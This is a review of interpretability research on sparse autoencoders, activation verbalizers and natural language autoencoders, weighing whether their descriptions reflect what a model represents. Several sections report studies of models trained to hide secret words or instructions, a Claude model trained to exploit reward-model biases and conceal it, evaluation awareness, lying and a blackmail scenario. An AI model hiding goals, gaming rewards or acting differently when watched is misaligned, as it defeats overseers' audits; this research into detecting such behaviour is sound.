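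In another test, *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) compared a trained encoder with a completely random one that had the same number of entries and the same number active. It measured how well each matched related items in areas such as formal mathematics and biomedical terminology. The trained encoder did significantly better in 16 of 17 comparisons, while the random one did worse than the original activations.

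### Dictionaries for networks that have learned nothing

A fully trained dictionary can also look convincing when the network is random. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model explained each dictionary entry, then used the explanation to judge whether marked words in new passages activated that entry.

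In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped at different depths. The gap was wider in small models. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave each occurrence of a word a new random vector. This suggests that the entries relied on word identity. Random networks preserve that identity, which is also why untrained networks are a strong baseline for probes.

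Heap and colleagues did find a measure that separated trained networks from random ones. They calculated the entropy of the tokens that activated each entry most strongly. An entry that responds only to "apple" has an entropy of zero, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of three bits. The entropy rose with depth in trained networks, as expected if later layers represent more abstract features, but stayed low in random networks.

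An entry for the word "apple" rightly gets a high interpretability score because its description predicts exactly when it will be active, but the entry is not evidence that the network learned anything.

Properties that a network has to work out from its input provide a better test. Shi and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Karvonen and colleagues on networks trained to predict chess moves from a list of earlier moves. The list doesn't give every piece's position, so the network has to track the board. The researchers used dictionary entries to reconstruct the board, scoring 0.85 for a trained network and 0.01 for a random one, so the dictionaries had captured information about the board that the network learned in training. Linear probes on the trained network scored 0.98, so the dictionaries missed some of what the activations contained.

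This test also needed a control, because the dictionaries scored 0.52 even in the network's first layer, where probes found little information about the board. The score was that high because many pieces were on their starting squares, and excluding those pieces reduced it to 0.01.

### Different seeds, different features

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also found high interpretability scores for a random version of GPT-2, but the entries did not recur when the sparse autoencoder started from a different random seed. If training discovers features already in the network, different seeds should lead to the same ones.

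Separate training runs of a sparse autoencoder often do not learn the same entries, even for trained networks. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of sparse autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They then matched the entries across each pair to maximize average similarity. An entry counted as shared if its encoder weights and decoder direction both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner.

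Two dictionaries for Pythia 160M, each with about 32,000 entries, shared 42% of them. Two for Llama 3 8B, each with about 131,000 entries, shared 30%. Larger dictionaries shared a smaller fraction of their entries, and longer training increased the fraction. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a dictionary's entries appeared in no other run.

Many of the unshared entries were still interpretable. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. Its partner in the other dictionary, with a cosine similarity of only 0.10, was active on short groups of characters inside longer words. So one training run can miss features that another finds.

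Two dictionaries can disagree without either being wrong. Suppose a network represents the days of the week on a circle in a plane. One dictionary could cover the plane with directions at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another with directions at 60°, 180° and 300°. Either set can reconstruct any point on the circle using at most two entries. But each direction is 60° from the nearest one in the other set, a cosine of 0.5, so the dictionaries would share no entries. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes the general case, in which a sparse autoencoder captures a curved concept with a group of directions whose span contains it. The group can reflect something real about the network even if each direction in it is arbitrary.

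Agreement between runs doesn't prove that an entry is real, either. Two runs with the same loss could both learn an unnecessary entry for "French text about animals". They may also agree because they started from the same seed. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that this was true of every dictionary in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection. They suspect this is why other researchers could match entries across layers so well.

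The sparsity rule also affects how much dictionaries agree across seeds. ReLU dictionaries agreed more than TopK dictionaries, although TopK was by far the best at recovering known features in the artificial data. Choosing a method for its stability alone would therefore be risky.

### Do dictionaries beat simpler methods?

An ordinary probe is the obvious alternative for detecting a known concept. Shi and colleagues report that in 2025 Kantamneni and colleagues compared probes on dictionary coefficients with logistic regression on the activations under four difficult conditions: scarce data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. The probes on dictionary coefficients did better on some datasets but worse on average in all four conditions. Adding dictionary coefficients to a set of other methods did not consistently help. The coefficients are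 computed from the activations, so they could have helped only by making the activations' information easier to use.

Sparse probing does not require a trained dictionary. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) took a dictionary directly from the matrix that a Gemma model uses to turn its final activation into scores for the next word. This dictionary kept 92–100% of a trained dictionary's advantage over chance. The language model had learned the matrix, so the dictionary was not random, but nobody had trained it to reconstruct activations.

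Dictionaries might still be useful for controlling a network. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (Kendiukhov, 2026) tested this on AION-1, a network that estimates properties of galaxies. Besides an image, AION-1 can receive a mask that marks where a survey's software detected an object. Shifting the mask by 25 pixels lowered AION-1's brightness estimates by a median of 79%, although the image stayed the same.

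Kendiukhov tried to undo this effect by adding a direction to the network's activations. The simplest candidate was a difference of means, the average activation with correct masks minus the average with shifted ones. Kendiukhov also trained 15 sparse autoencoders with different sizes, sparsity levels and seeds, and built a direction from each, using the entries that responded most selectively to a correct mask. The other candidates were a random direction and one from principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. All the directions had the same length.

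| Direction | Share of the lost brightness recovered |
|---|---|
| Random | 13.4% |
| 15 dictionaries | 26.0–74.7% (median 52.2%) |
| Difference of means | 64.3% |
| Principal component analysis | 68.1–73.4% |

All 15 dictionaries did better than the random direction, so they had captured something about how AION-1 uses the mask. But 13 of them did worse than the difference of means, which takes a single subtraction. The experiment covers one network and one effect, which Kendiukhov already knew about, so it does not test whether a dictionary could reveal an effect nobody had thought to look for.

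Three dictionaries that differed only in their seed, with the same size and sparsity, recovered 62.8%, 63.9% and 45.5%. Kendiukhov concludes that testing a single dictionary gives little evidence about the method, because results can differ more between seeds than between methods. Choosing the dictionary with the best reconstruction would not have helped, since it recovered 53.5%. The dictionary that recovered the most had a worse reconstruction than average and used only 10.5% of its entries.

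## When a language model describes activations, whose knowledge does it report?

The directions in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary have no names, so someone has to work out what each one represents. A verbalizer writes the description itself, in answer to a question such as "What is this person's favourite food?" Unlike a probe, it needs no list of possible answers. But it is a language model with broad general knowledge, so it can write a plausible answer to almost any question, even when the activations don't contain one.

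### Putting an activation into a prompt

A language model gives every token in its prompt an activation and updates it at each layer. Researchers can interrupt this process and replace one token's activation with one copied from another run. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, use this to find out what an activation contains:

1. The target model reads a passage that mentions the United States, and the researchers copy the activation of the word "States" at one layer.
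2. The verbalizer, usually a second copy of the same model, receives the prompt "The largest city in x".
3. At a chosen layer, the copied activation replaces the activation of "x".
4. The verbalizer continues the sentence. Its answer counts as correct if the next 20 tokens include "New York City".

The method can show how a model gradually works out what a name refers to. For "Diana, Princess of Wales", the verbalizer described a country in the United Kingdom when given activations from the first two layers, and Diana herself when given activations from the sixth.

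SelfIE (Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024), developed at about the same time, puts the activation where a message would normally be and prompts the model to summarise the message. Neither method requires any training.

*LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) introduces latent interpretation tuning (LIT), which trains the verbalizer on activations paired with questions and answers. Some of these are about a conversation in which the assistant is instructed to talk like a pirate. LIT inserts the activations of all the tokens in a passage, whereas Patchscopes inserts the activations of only one.

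Activation oracles are verbalizers with broader training. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, used about a million examples. These included the LIT data, yes-or-no questions about texts, and a task in which the oracle had to predict the tokens just before or after the ones whose activations it received. The oracle adds each target activation *v* to the activation *h* of a placeholder token:

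$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The fraction scales *v* to length 1, and multiplying by the length of *h* makes *v* as long as *h*. Activations from different layers therefore all have the same strength relative to *h*.

### Where a correct answer can come from

Suppose the verbalizer does write "New York City". There are three possible sources:

- **The target model's knowledge:** the target recalled the fact as it read "States", so the activation contained it.
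- **The input text:** the passage named the city, and the activation kept a record of the passage.
- **The verbalizer's knowledge:** the activation identified only the United States, and the verbalizer supplied the city.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that the verbalizer's later layers can add information that the activation never held.

A comparison with and without the activation cannot separate these sources. SelfIE makes this comparison for every word it writes, defining the word's relevancy score as its probability with the activation minus its probability without it. The score identifies text that merely continues the sentence. Once the verbalizer has written "Mount Everest is a popular", for example, "tourist attraction" is likely with or without the activation. But an activation that identifies only the United States also makes "New York City" much more likely, so the city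 would get a high score even though the verbalizer supplied it.

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) try to separate what the network encodes from what the decoder adds. They call information privileged if a model's internal states reveal it and outside access, such as prompting, does not.

### Answering from the text alone

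Li and colleagues started with a test that earlier work had used to evaluate verbalizers. The target is given a passage that mentions a country, food, athlete, product or star. The verbalizer then has to state a fact about it, such as the country's currency, without being given its name. They gave the passage and the question to an ordinary copy of the model as an input-only baseline.

| Method | Llama 3 | Ministral |
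|---|---|---|
| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Unlike the EEG-to-text systems that did as well on noise as on real EEG, LIT does get information from its input here, because the question does not name the country or athlete. But the information it gets from the activations may be no more than the passage itself.

To check whether that was possible, the researchers trained another copy of Llama 3 to reconstruct a passage from its activations at layer 15, then gave the reconstructed text and the question to an ordinary Llama 3. This two-step method also averaged 0.64. It matched or beat LIT on four of the six kinds of fact, but did worse on athletes' sports (0.76 against 0.84) and positions (0.58 against 0.66). Unsurprisingly, the text was recoverable, since different prompts almost never share an activation. The experiment shows that LIT could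 have succeeded by recovering the text, but it doesn't establish whether LIT did so.

Another weakness of the test is that the target and the verbalizer were copies of the same model. Both contain the same information about currencies, so we can't tell from a correct answer which copy supplied it. Using a different model as the verbalizer would help, but it works badly. When Ministral verbalized Llama 3's activations with LIT, its scores on the six kinds of fact fell to between 0 and 0.20.

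Some researchers have concluded from such gaps that models have privileged access to their own internals. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) gives a simpler explanation. A copy of the target already works with activations in the target's format, while any other model must first learn to translate them.

### Teaching the facts to one model only

Another way to separate two copies of a model is to teach one of them something new. Li and colleagues invented 72 people, each with a home country and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. They trained the target, but not the verbalizer, on 500 biographies and interviews for each person. Then they collected the target's activations as it read "My name is" followed by the person's name.

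One version used only made-up names and attributes. Gravos Brixuna, for example, comes from Veloria and plays Zephyrball. The target model completed statements about these people with 50% to 92% accuracy, depending on the attribute. LIT and Patchscopes both scored 0 on all six attributes.

That result is weaker evidence against the verbalizer than it seems, because the verbalizer could succeed only by writing "Zephyrball", a word it had never encountered. The target model may also fail to retrieve Gravos's favourite sport when it reads only his name, in which case the activations did not contain the answer.

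A version with real attributes avoids the vocabulary problem. The researchers first gave people attributes that fitted their names, so Mohammad Aziz came from Pakistan and liked cricket. Then they shuffled the attributes, so he came from France and liked skiing. The table shows how often LIT's answers matched each set of attributes when the target had learned the shuffled set.

| LIT's answer matched | Country | Food | Drink | Music | Sport | Board game |
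|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shuffled facts the target had learned | 3% | 3% | 0% | 6% | 8% | 1% |
| The original facts that fitted the name | 94% | 17% | 3% | 49% | 36% | 42% |

This is why it is informative to test a target and a verbalizer that have learned different facts. If both models would predict that Mohammad Aziz is Pakistani, we can't tell which one the answer "Pakistan" came from. If the target has learned "France" and the verbalizer would answer "Pakistan" on its own, then "France" is evidence that the answer reflects the target's knowledge, and "Pakistan" is evidence that it doesn't.

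When the target had learned the original facts instead, LIT named the country that fit only 72% of the time. So its high score for countries did not depend on what the target had learned from the biographies.

Li and colleagues conclude that the verbalizer was relying on its own knowledge of names. That is plausible, but the target started as an ordinary Llama model with the same associations, so its activations may still have marked the name as Pakistani after training. LIT missed what the target had newly learned, but the experiment cannot show which model supplied "Pakistan".

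### How much could guessing explain?

The researchers then reversed the mismatch by teaching made-up facts to the verbalizer. This time they used 200 people, with at most ten possible labels for each attribute, and taught the verbalizer the facts about 160 of them. They tested it on both a target that had learned the facts and an ordinary Llama model that had not.

| Attribute | LIT, target had learned the facts | LIT, target had not | Patchscopes, target had learned the facts | Patchscopes, target had not |
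|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 20% | 12% | 18% | 24% |
| Food | 25% | 45% | 35% | 38% |
| Drink | 33% | 28% | 33% | 34% |
| Music | 23% | 23% | 47% | 42% |
| Sport | 15% | 26% | 34% | 35% |
| Board game | 28% | 28% | 43% | 50% |
| Average | 24% | 27% | 35% | 37% |

A faithful verbalizer should score zero when the target has learned nothing about these people. Li and colleagues attribute the higher scores to facts that the verbalizer had learned and the target had not.

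A verbalizer can also score above zero by guessing, particularly with Patchscopes. The researchers insert each activation into every layer of the verbalizer in turn, which gives 32 outputs for this model, and count the answer as correct if any output is right. If the outputs name only four different labels out of ten equally common ones, one of them will be right 40% of the time by chance, which is more than Patchscopes averaged.

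Li and colleagues had found this effect with the shuffled facts. They asked an ordinary Llama model the same question once for each layer, without any activations, and again accepted any correct answer. It scored 19% on both sports and board games, while Patchscopes scored 24% and 27%. The same control would have been useful here.

LIT gives only one answer, so if the ten labels were equally common, guessing would score 10%, well below LIT's 27%. But if the most common label applied to about 27% of the people, always guessing that label would match LIT's score.

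The verbalizer's own knowledge doesn't explain the scores well either. Before the researchers trained it to read activations, it could complete an average of 69% of the facts it had learned, so 27% is surprisingly low if it was reporting those facts. When the target had learned the facts, the test covered only the 40 people missing from the verbalizer's training, so the verbalizer had no knowledge of them to report.

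The claim that the verbalizer substitutes its own facts is therefore weaker than it appears from the table. But accounting for guessing doesn't make the verbalizers' results any better. If the two tests were about equally hard, teaching the target the facts did not raise either method's average. A linear probe on the activations of the target that had learned the facts averaged only 25%, so those activations may have contained little for any method to read.

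### Secrets that are missing from the prompt

Karvonen and colleagues have better evidence that a verbalizer can report what the target learned. They tested their oracle on 20 versions of a Gemma model, each trained to help a user guess a secret word without saying it. They had trained the oracle only on activations from the original Gemma, and the prompts did not contain the word. The oracle named the right word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations. If all 20 models received the same prompts, an oracle that only recovered the prompt text would give the same answer for each and could be right for only one model in 20, or 5%.

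Another test used a Llama model that follows secret instructions written in its prompt in an encoding called base64. The oracle identified the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method. This result is weaker evidence of privileged information, because an oracle could recover the encoded text and decode it, just as the target does.

The researchers also gave the oracle the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original model's activations on the same prompt. Subtraction removes much of what the prompt contributes and leaves what the training changed. From these differences, the oracle could often identify the subject of the training, such as risky financial advice, even when the prompts were unrelated to it. It did about as well as an existing method that needed tuning for each task.

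Karvonen and colleagues then made their own version of the invented-people test, with 100 people and shuffled real attributes. For the open-weight models, accuracy rose from about 5% without oracle training to about 14% with it. Often only three to five of the 100 people shared a given food or sport, so always naming it would score 3–5%. The oracle therefore seems to have recovered some of the new facts, but far from all of them, since the target models answered over 80% of open-ended questions correctly.

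The oracle scored 35% with Claude Haiku 3.5. Broader training made no clear difference to this score, and the researchers suggest that Claude may have stored the facts differently.

### Recovering nearby text

The oracle's training gives it a lot of practice at recovering text. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) reports that about 600,000 of the million training examples involve predicting words before or after a position in a document. An oracle can therefore answer a question by working out the nearby words and paraphrasing them, which the paper calls text inversion. If a model has just written about modular arithmetic and the oracle reports that the model is "uncertain about modular arithmetic", anyone could have guessed that from the text.

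The researchers tested this by keeping the words the same and changing the information in the prompt. One version of a problem gave the length and width of a swimming pool, while the other gave only the area, which left out information the model needed. They took neutral phrases from the model's reasoning about complete problems, such as "That means we only need to", and inserted them into its reasoning about incomplete ones. The oracle received activations from these phrases and was asked whether the model was missing information. Its answer was the same in 53 of 54 pairs.

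The activations must have differed somewhat between the two versions, but the phrases may have been too bland for that difference to encode the missing measurements. A probe trained on the same activations could have tested whether it did.

In another experiment, the researchers found cases where the oracle correctly explained why a model had started to doubt its reasoning. They then changed the earlier reasoning to give the model a different doubt, but kept the words that the oracle read. The oracle's answer changed correctly in 8 of 15 cases. Every time, it repeated a keyword from just before the words it read. Text inversion predicts this repetition, but a genuine doubt will also often concern something the model has just written.

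The oracle's own knowledge also complicated a study by Jakkli and colleagues, which tested whether Qwen, a Chinese model, was withholding information about three censored topics. The oracle was a fine-tuned copy of Qwen and already had information about those topics. It detected censorship in five of nine tests with activations and in seven of nine without them. Nine tests are too few to show that activations made it worse, but the results give no reason to think the activations helped. The researchers suspect that oracle training had partly removed Qwen's tendency to avoid the topics. Their conference paper, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026), recommends that every evaluation include a run without activations.

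Some of the oracle's failures may come from how researchers score it. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) reports that oracles based on Qwen tend to answer "No" to everything. On one test for sycophancy, the original oracle was right only 50% of the time, but it tended to give "Yes" a higher probability when "Yes" was correct, with an AUROC of 0.83.

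Bauer and colleagues argue that this largely explains the earlier study's poor results on sycophancy. That study already reported AUROCs (about 0.55 to 0.60), so the explanation works only if the researchers calculated them from the yes-or-no answers instead of the probabilities.

### The same text from different models

Text inversion fails as an explanation when the text stays the same but the right answer changes. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, created such a case by training three versions of each of four language models. Each version learned to hint at a different secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without saying it. They then gave the three versions identical prompts and read their activations with a verbalizer trained only on the original model. The verbalizer came from a natural language autoencoder,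 where it was trained to describe activations well enough for a second model to rebuild them from the descriptions.

The verbalizer produced the right word at 12% to 25% of the positions in the prompt, and a word belonging to another version at no more than 2.8%. The text and the verbalizer were the same for all three versions, so the difference in its answers had to come from the target. This is the clearest evidence that a verbalizer can convey privileged information.

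Recovering the word "moon" need not contradict the failures with invented people. A model that has to hint at "moon" throughout a conversation may keep the word active almost everywhere, whereas Mohammad Aziz's favourite sport is relevant only when somebody asks about it. "Moon" is also already in the verbalizer's vocabulary.

Secret-word models may also be unusually easy to read because their training adds a strong, constant signal to their activations, a suggestion that Jakkli and colleagues mention. In their own tests, the oracle detected this kind of signal very well. When they added a faint "pirate" direction to a model's activations, the oracle described thoughts of the sea and adventure before the model's writing had noticeably changed. Karvonen and colleagues tried to weaken any constant signal in the secret-word models by making 90% of the training data ordinary conversation.

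Even in these favourable cases, most individual answers are wrong or leave out the secret. Bauer and colleagues suggest asking the oracle the same question several times and keeping only consistent answers. On one version of the secret-word test, the oracle was right 46.6% of the time. Requiring at least eight of ten answers to agree raised this to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of cases met that threshold. This method filters out guesses that vary between attempts, but it would not filter out "Pakistan" for Mohammad Aziz if the verbalizer gave that answer every time.

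## Does accurate reconstruction show that a description is true?

Comparing a verbalizer's description with the activation itself is a stronger check than asking the verbalizer the same question repeatedly. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, which Anthropic published in May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues tried to build such a check into training. Their method turns each description back into an activation and measures how close it comes to the original. Chalnev independently developed a similar method.

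### From activation to text and back

An autoencoder compresses its input into a code and then reconstructs the input from that code. In a natural language autoencoder, the code is English text. It consists of two language models that both start as copies of the target model:

1. The verbalizer receives one activation, *h*, in place of a token in its prompt. It writes a description, *z*, usually a few short paragraphs.
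2. The reconstructor reads *z* and produces an estimate of *h*. It has only the target model's layers up to the one that *h* came from, plus a learned map that converts its last activation into the estimate.

With *V* for the verbalizer and *R* for the reconstructor, training minimises

$$\text{loss} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim V(\cdot \mid h)}\big[\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2\big]$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, which makes a description more likely if the reconstructor's error in reconstructing from it was small.

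The verbalizer and reconstructor first need a warm start, because a fresh copy of the target model writes nonsense when it receives an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cut off texts at random points and recorded the activation of the last token. Claude Opus 4.5, given only the text, summarized the information a language model would need to predict the next words. The verbalizer then learned to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. Explained variance was about 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and rose to between 0.6 and 0.8 with the main training. A penalty during the main training kept the verbalizer's writing close to the style it had learned from Claude.

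### Why the loss does not require true sentences

The description affects the loss only through the activation that the reconstructor makes from it. Suppose the verbalizer writes "about dogs" for texts about dogs and "about cats" for texts about cats, and the reconstructor recovers both activations perfectly. If we swap the two labels in both models, the verbalizer writes "about cats" for texts about dogs, and the reconstructor turns "about cats" into the activation for texts about dogs. The loss is still zero, even though every description is now false.

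The same is true of any one-to-one relabelling *π* of the descriptions. If the new verbalizer writes *π*(*z*) wherever the old one wrote *z*, and the new reconstructor undoes the relabelling before reading, then

$$R'(\pi(z)) = R(\pi^{-1}(\pi(z))) = R(z)$$

So the loss is the same for the true descriptions and the relabelled ones. Only the warm start, the penalty and the models' existing knowledge of English make "dogs" the more likely word for dogs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the objective doesn't require a description to be readable or even related in meaning to the activation. In some early runs without a warm start, the text degenerated into gibberish while the explained variance rose.

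### Evidence that the descriptions are informative

The descriptions have nevertheless led to real discoveries. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the descriptions referred to Russian well before the model replied in it, and before the prompt mentioned vodka. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected faulty training data and found examples that paired English translations of foreign prompts with untranslated responses. The autoencoder had referred to Russian without being asked about languages, whereas an activation oracle asked whether the model thought the user was Russian might have guessed "yes".

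Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the reconstructor relied on a hidden code in the descriptions, such as the order of points or the choice of synonyms. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered explained variance only slightly, so the reconstructor relies mostly on the ordinary meaning of the text. But a paraphrase preserves false statements. If the verbalizer always wrote "cats" for dogs, the French version would contain "chats", and the reconstructor could still recover the activation for dogs.

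In another test, researchers edited the descriptions to change the model's behaviour. Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its activation at the line break mentioned "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit-related words to mouse-related ones, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's real activation. When they scaled the difference up enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines made little sense.

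The added direction could have just made the word "mouse" more likely, so a second experiment avoided naming the desired answer. The system prompt offered a reward for even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one. Opus usually gave an even number. Changing "rewarded" to "penalised" in the descriptions produced a direction that made odd answers more common and worked better than a random direction. However, the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

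These experiments show that the reconstructor can turn an edited sentence into a direction that has roughly the intended effect on the model. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that the model may have responded to the "penalised" direction as it would to a new instruction. In that case, the original activation could have represented the prompt's wording or a tendency to answer with even numbers, rather than a belief about rewards.

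### Does the model know it is being tested?

Claude may behave differently if it recognises a safety test, even if it never writes that it has. To look for signs of this recognition, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated descriptions for 50 random tokens in each response. They counted a response as showing awareness if any of its descriptions referred to an evaluation.

Only 2 of 50 internal coding conversations met this criterion, and both were about designing evaluations. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those the model never wrote that it suspected a test. Steering the model's activations towards a representation of being tested raised the rate on all six evaluations tried, and steering away lowered it. Rewriting prompts to be more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations tried.

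The results all went in the predicted direction. This is good evidence that the descriptions track a real difference between tests and ordinary use, but weaker evidence of a belief. Šekrst and Geld argue that a representation of artificial wording or an exam-like format would respond to these changes in the same way. Someone who read only the prompts could also notice many of those cues.

The measure can also miss awareness of being tested. In a scenario that tempted Claude to blackmail an engineer, its suspicion of a test appeared more often in its responses than in the descriptions. This is partly because only 50 tokens were sampled from a long response, but the suspicion was missing even from descriptions of tokens next to where Claude wrote it.

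### Whose knowledge solved the audit?

A more practical test examined whether natural language autoencoders help find out why a model misbehaves. The audited model was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on fictional documents about a supposed Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. Reward models score a language model's answers during training, and one of the listed biases was a preference for recipes that include chocolate. Further training taught the audited model to exploit most of these biases and hide that it was doing so.

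An AI agent had to discover the odd behaviour and that the model represented this behaviour as exploiting documented biases. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents with the natural language autoencoder could succeed without access to the model's training data, a result they had not reliably seen with earlier tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then found descriptions of this as a known reward-model bias. Sparse autoencoders revealed individual biases, such as the one for chocolate, but not the idea that connected them. The natural language autoencoder mainly helped agents make that connection, since it did not significantly increase the number of biases they found.

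The autoencoder's training texts did not include the fictional documents, but its verbalizer began as a copy of the audited model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the verbalizer's weights therefore already held the hidden fact. The activation may have indicated only an unnecessary mention of chocolate, and the verbalizer may have supplied the rest.

Differences between layers provide some evidence against this explanation. Descriptions from autoencoders trained on a later layer mentioned specific biases but not reward models, although these autoencoders had the same starting knowledge. Earlier work had also found no features for reward-model bias in later layers. But each layer had a separately trained verbalizer, and mentions of the hidden fact also rose and fell during training for unknown reasons. Training a verbalizer from the ordinary Haiku 3.5 would be a better test.

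An auditor who only wants to know what the model learned may not care which copy supplied the answer, because both had the same training. But the source matters for any claim about what the model was representing when it wrote the recipe.

The secret-word test by Torrielli and colleagues in September 2026 avoids this confound because their verbalizers had never trained on the models that hid a word. Across all twelve fine-tuned models, the verbalizers named the right word at 14% to 27% of positions, even though the word itself appeared in only 3 of 384 transcripts. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the verbalizer named the word more often during the user's message (21%) than during the model's reply (15%), so the model was already representing the word before it wrote any hints.

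But this does not show that the audit worked the same way, because a single common word is much easier to convey than the idea that several odd habits exploit documented biases.

Torrielli and colleagues also applied the verbalizers to conversations in which models lied. For Llama, 67.5% of the descriptions that mentioned deception came from the system message, and many of these may just have reported an instruction to lie. Within the replies, descriptions mentioned deception at only 4.5% of positions in lies, though this was much higher than the 0.6% in honest answers.

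### How often are the descriptions false?

Some claims in a description are about the text the target model was reading, so anyone with the text can check them. In the autoencoder for Opus 4.6, about 64% of claims about the text's general theme were true, compared with 28% of claims about named people or things and 24% of claims about details. One description named a specific Korean chronicle when the text was about Korean historical records but never mentioned that chronicle. Even the false claims were usually related to the text's subject.

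Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, whereas it should have fallen if better reconstruction required truer descriptions. Deleting a true claim increased the reconstruction error more on average than deleting a false one, but the effect was too noisy to identify which individual claims were true.

They recommend reading descriptions for themes, giving more weight to claims that recur at several nearby tokens, and checking important findings with other methods. Recurring claims were more likely to be true. But the descriptions are not independent evidence, because one verbalizer writes them all from similar activations and can repeat the same mistake.

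None of these error rates covers claims about the model's plans or motives, which nobody can check against the text. Such claims could be more or less reliable than claims about details.

### A warm start on false statements

The verbalizer learns what a description should look like from Claude's summaries, so in a 2026 experiment, researchers tested what happens when those summaries are wrong. They used Anthropic's released code to train autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, varying only what Claude wrote for the warm start.

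First they added one sentence to every summary: "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The verbalizer learned to repeat it, but the main training removed it completely within 100 of about 780 steps. Next they asked Claude to write a love of Carthage into the summaries, and this was harder to remove. Mentions of Carthage fell to 9% of descriptions after 100 steps and 0.6% after 200. At the end, only 2 of 1,000 descriptions mentioned Carthage, and neither expressed any affection for it.

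The autoencoder passed these tests because the additions were useless for reconstruction. A sentence that is the same for every activation cannot help tell activations apart, and it uses up some of the description's 150-token limit. But a false statement that varies with the text can still carry information.

For the most important test, the researchers therefore asked Claude to make every statement false but related to the text. Given an advertisement for a Latin American textile workshop, Claude wrote that the craft came from fishing villages in fourteenth-century Portugal. After training, another Claude model split the descriptions of 1,000 new texts into separate claims and judged whether each was plausible, meaning true of the text.

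| | Normal warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Explained variance after all training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after all training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The main training narrowed the gap in explained variance from 0.28 to 0.02 but barely corrected the false descriptions. The gap in plausibility shrank from about 21 percentage points to 7, almost entirely because the normal autoencoder got worse. Anyone who compared only the final reconstruction scores would have thought the two autoencoders were nearly equivalent, although one made about eleven times as many plausible claims as the other.

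One likely reason is that Claude, even when told to lie, nearly always quoted the text's final words correctly. A typical description has three paragraphs, and the last is about the final token of the text. Earlier work had found that removing the last paragraph ruined the reconstruction, while removing both of the others had almost no effect. When the researchers kept only the last paragraph of Claude's normal summaries, the resulting autoencoder reached an explained variance of 0.67 after only 540 training steps. A score of 0.70 is therefore very weak evidence for anything in the other two paragraphs.

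The false statements may also have been informative in the way that "cats" is when it is used to mean dogs. Claude's inventions depended on the text, so a reconstructor could learn which inventions go with which kinds of text. The experiment does not show how much of the result each explanation accounts for.

It was also small, using one old model and 20,000 training documents, a fifth as many as Anthropic's configuration. Even its normal autoencoder made far fewer plausible claims than Anthropic's did for Opus 4.6. The result is no reason to expect that 99% of claims about a frontier model are false, but it does show that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well while almost everything it writes is false. Anthropic's results also suggest that better reconstruction doesn't imply truer descriptions, since its Opus autoencoder had much truer descriptions but a lower explained variance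 of 0.61. That comparison is rougher because the models and the procedures for judging claims were different.

### Identifying an activation without describing it correctly

Šekrst and Geld distinguish the part of a description that identifies an activation from the part that explains what it does. They imagine a description that says an activation responds to apologetic words such as "sorry" and reflects a decision by the model to break bad news gently. The first claim may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation, so the second could be false without making the reconstruction any worse.

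Sparse autoencoders can similarly explain most of the variance in artificial data while recovering almost none of the features that produced it. The directions they learn come without names, but a natural language autoencoder writes fluent sentences that readers can easily mistake for tested explanations.

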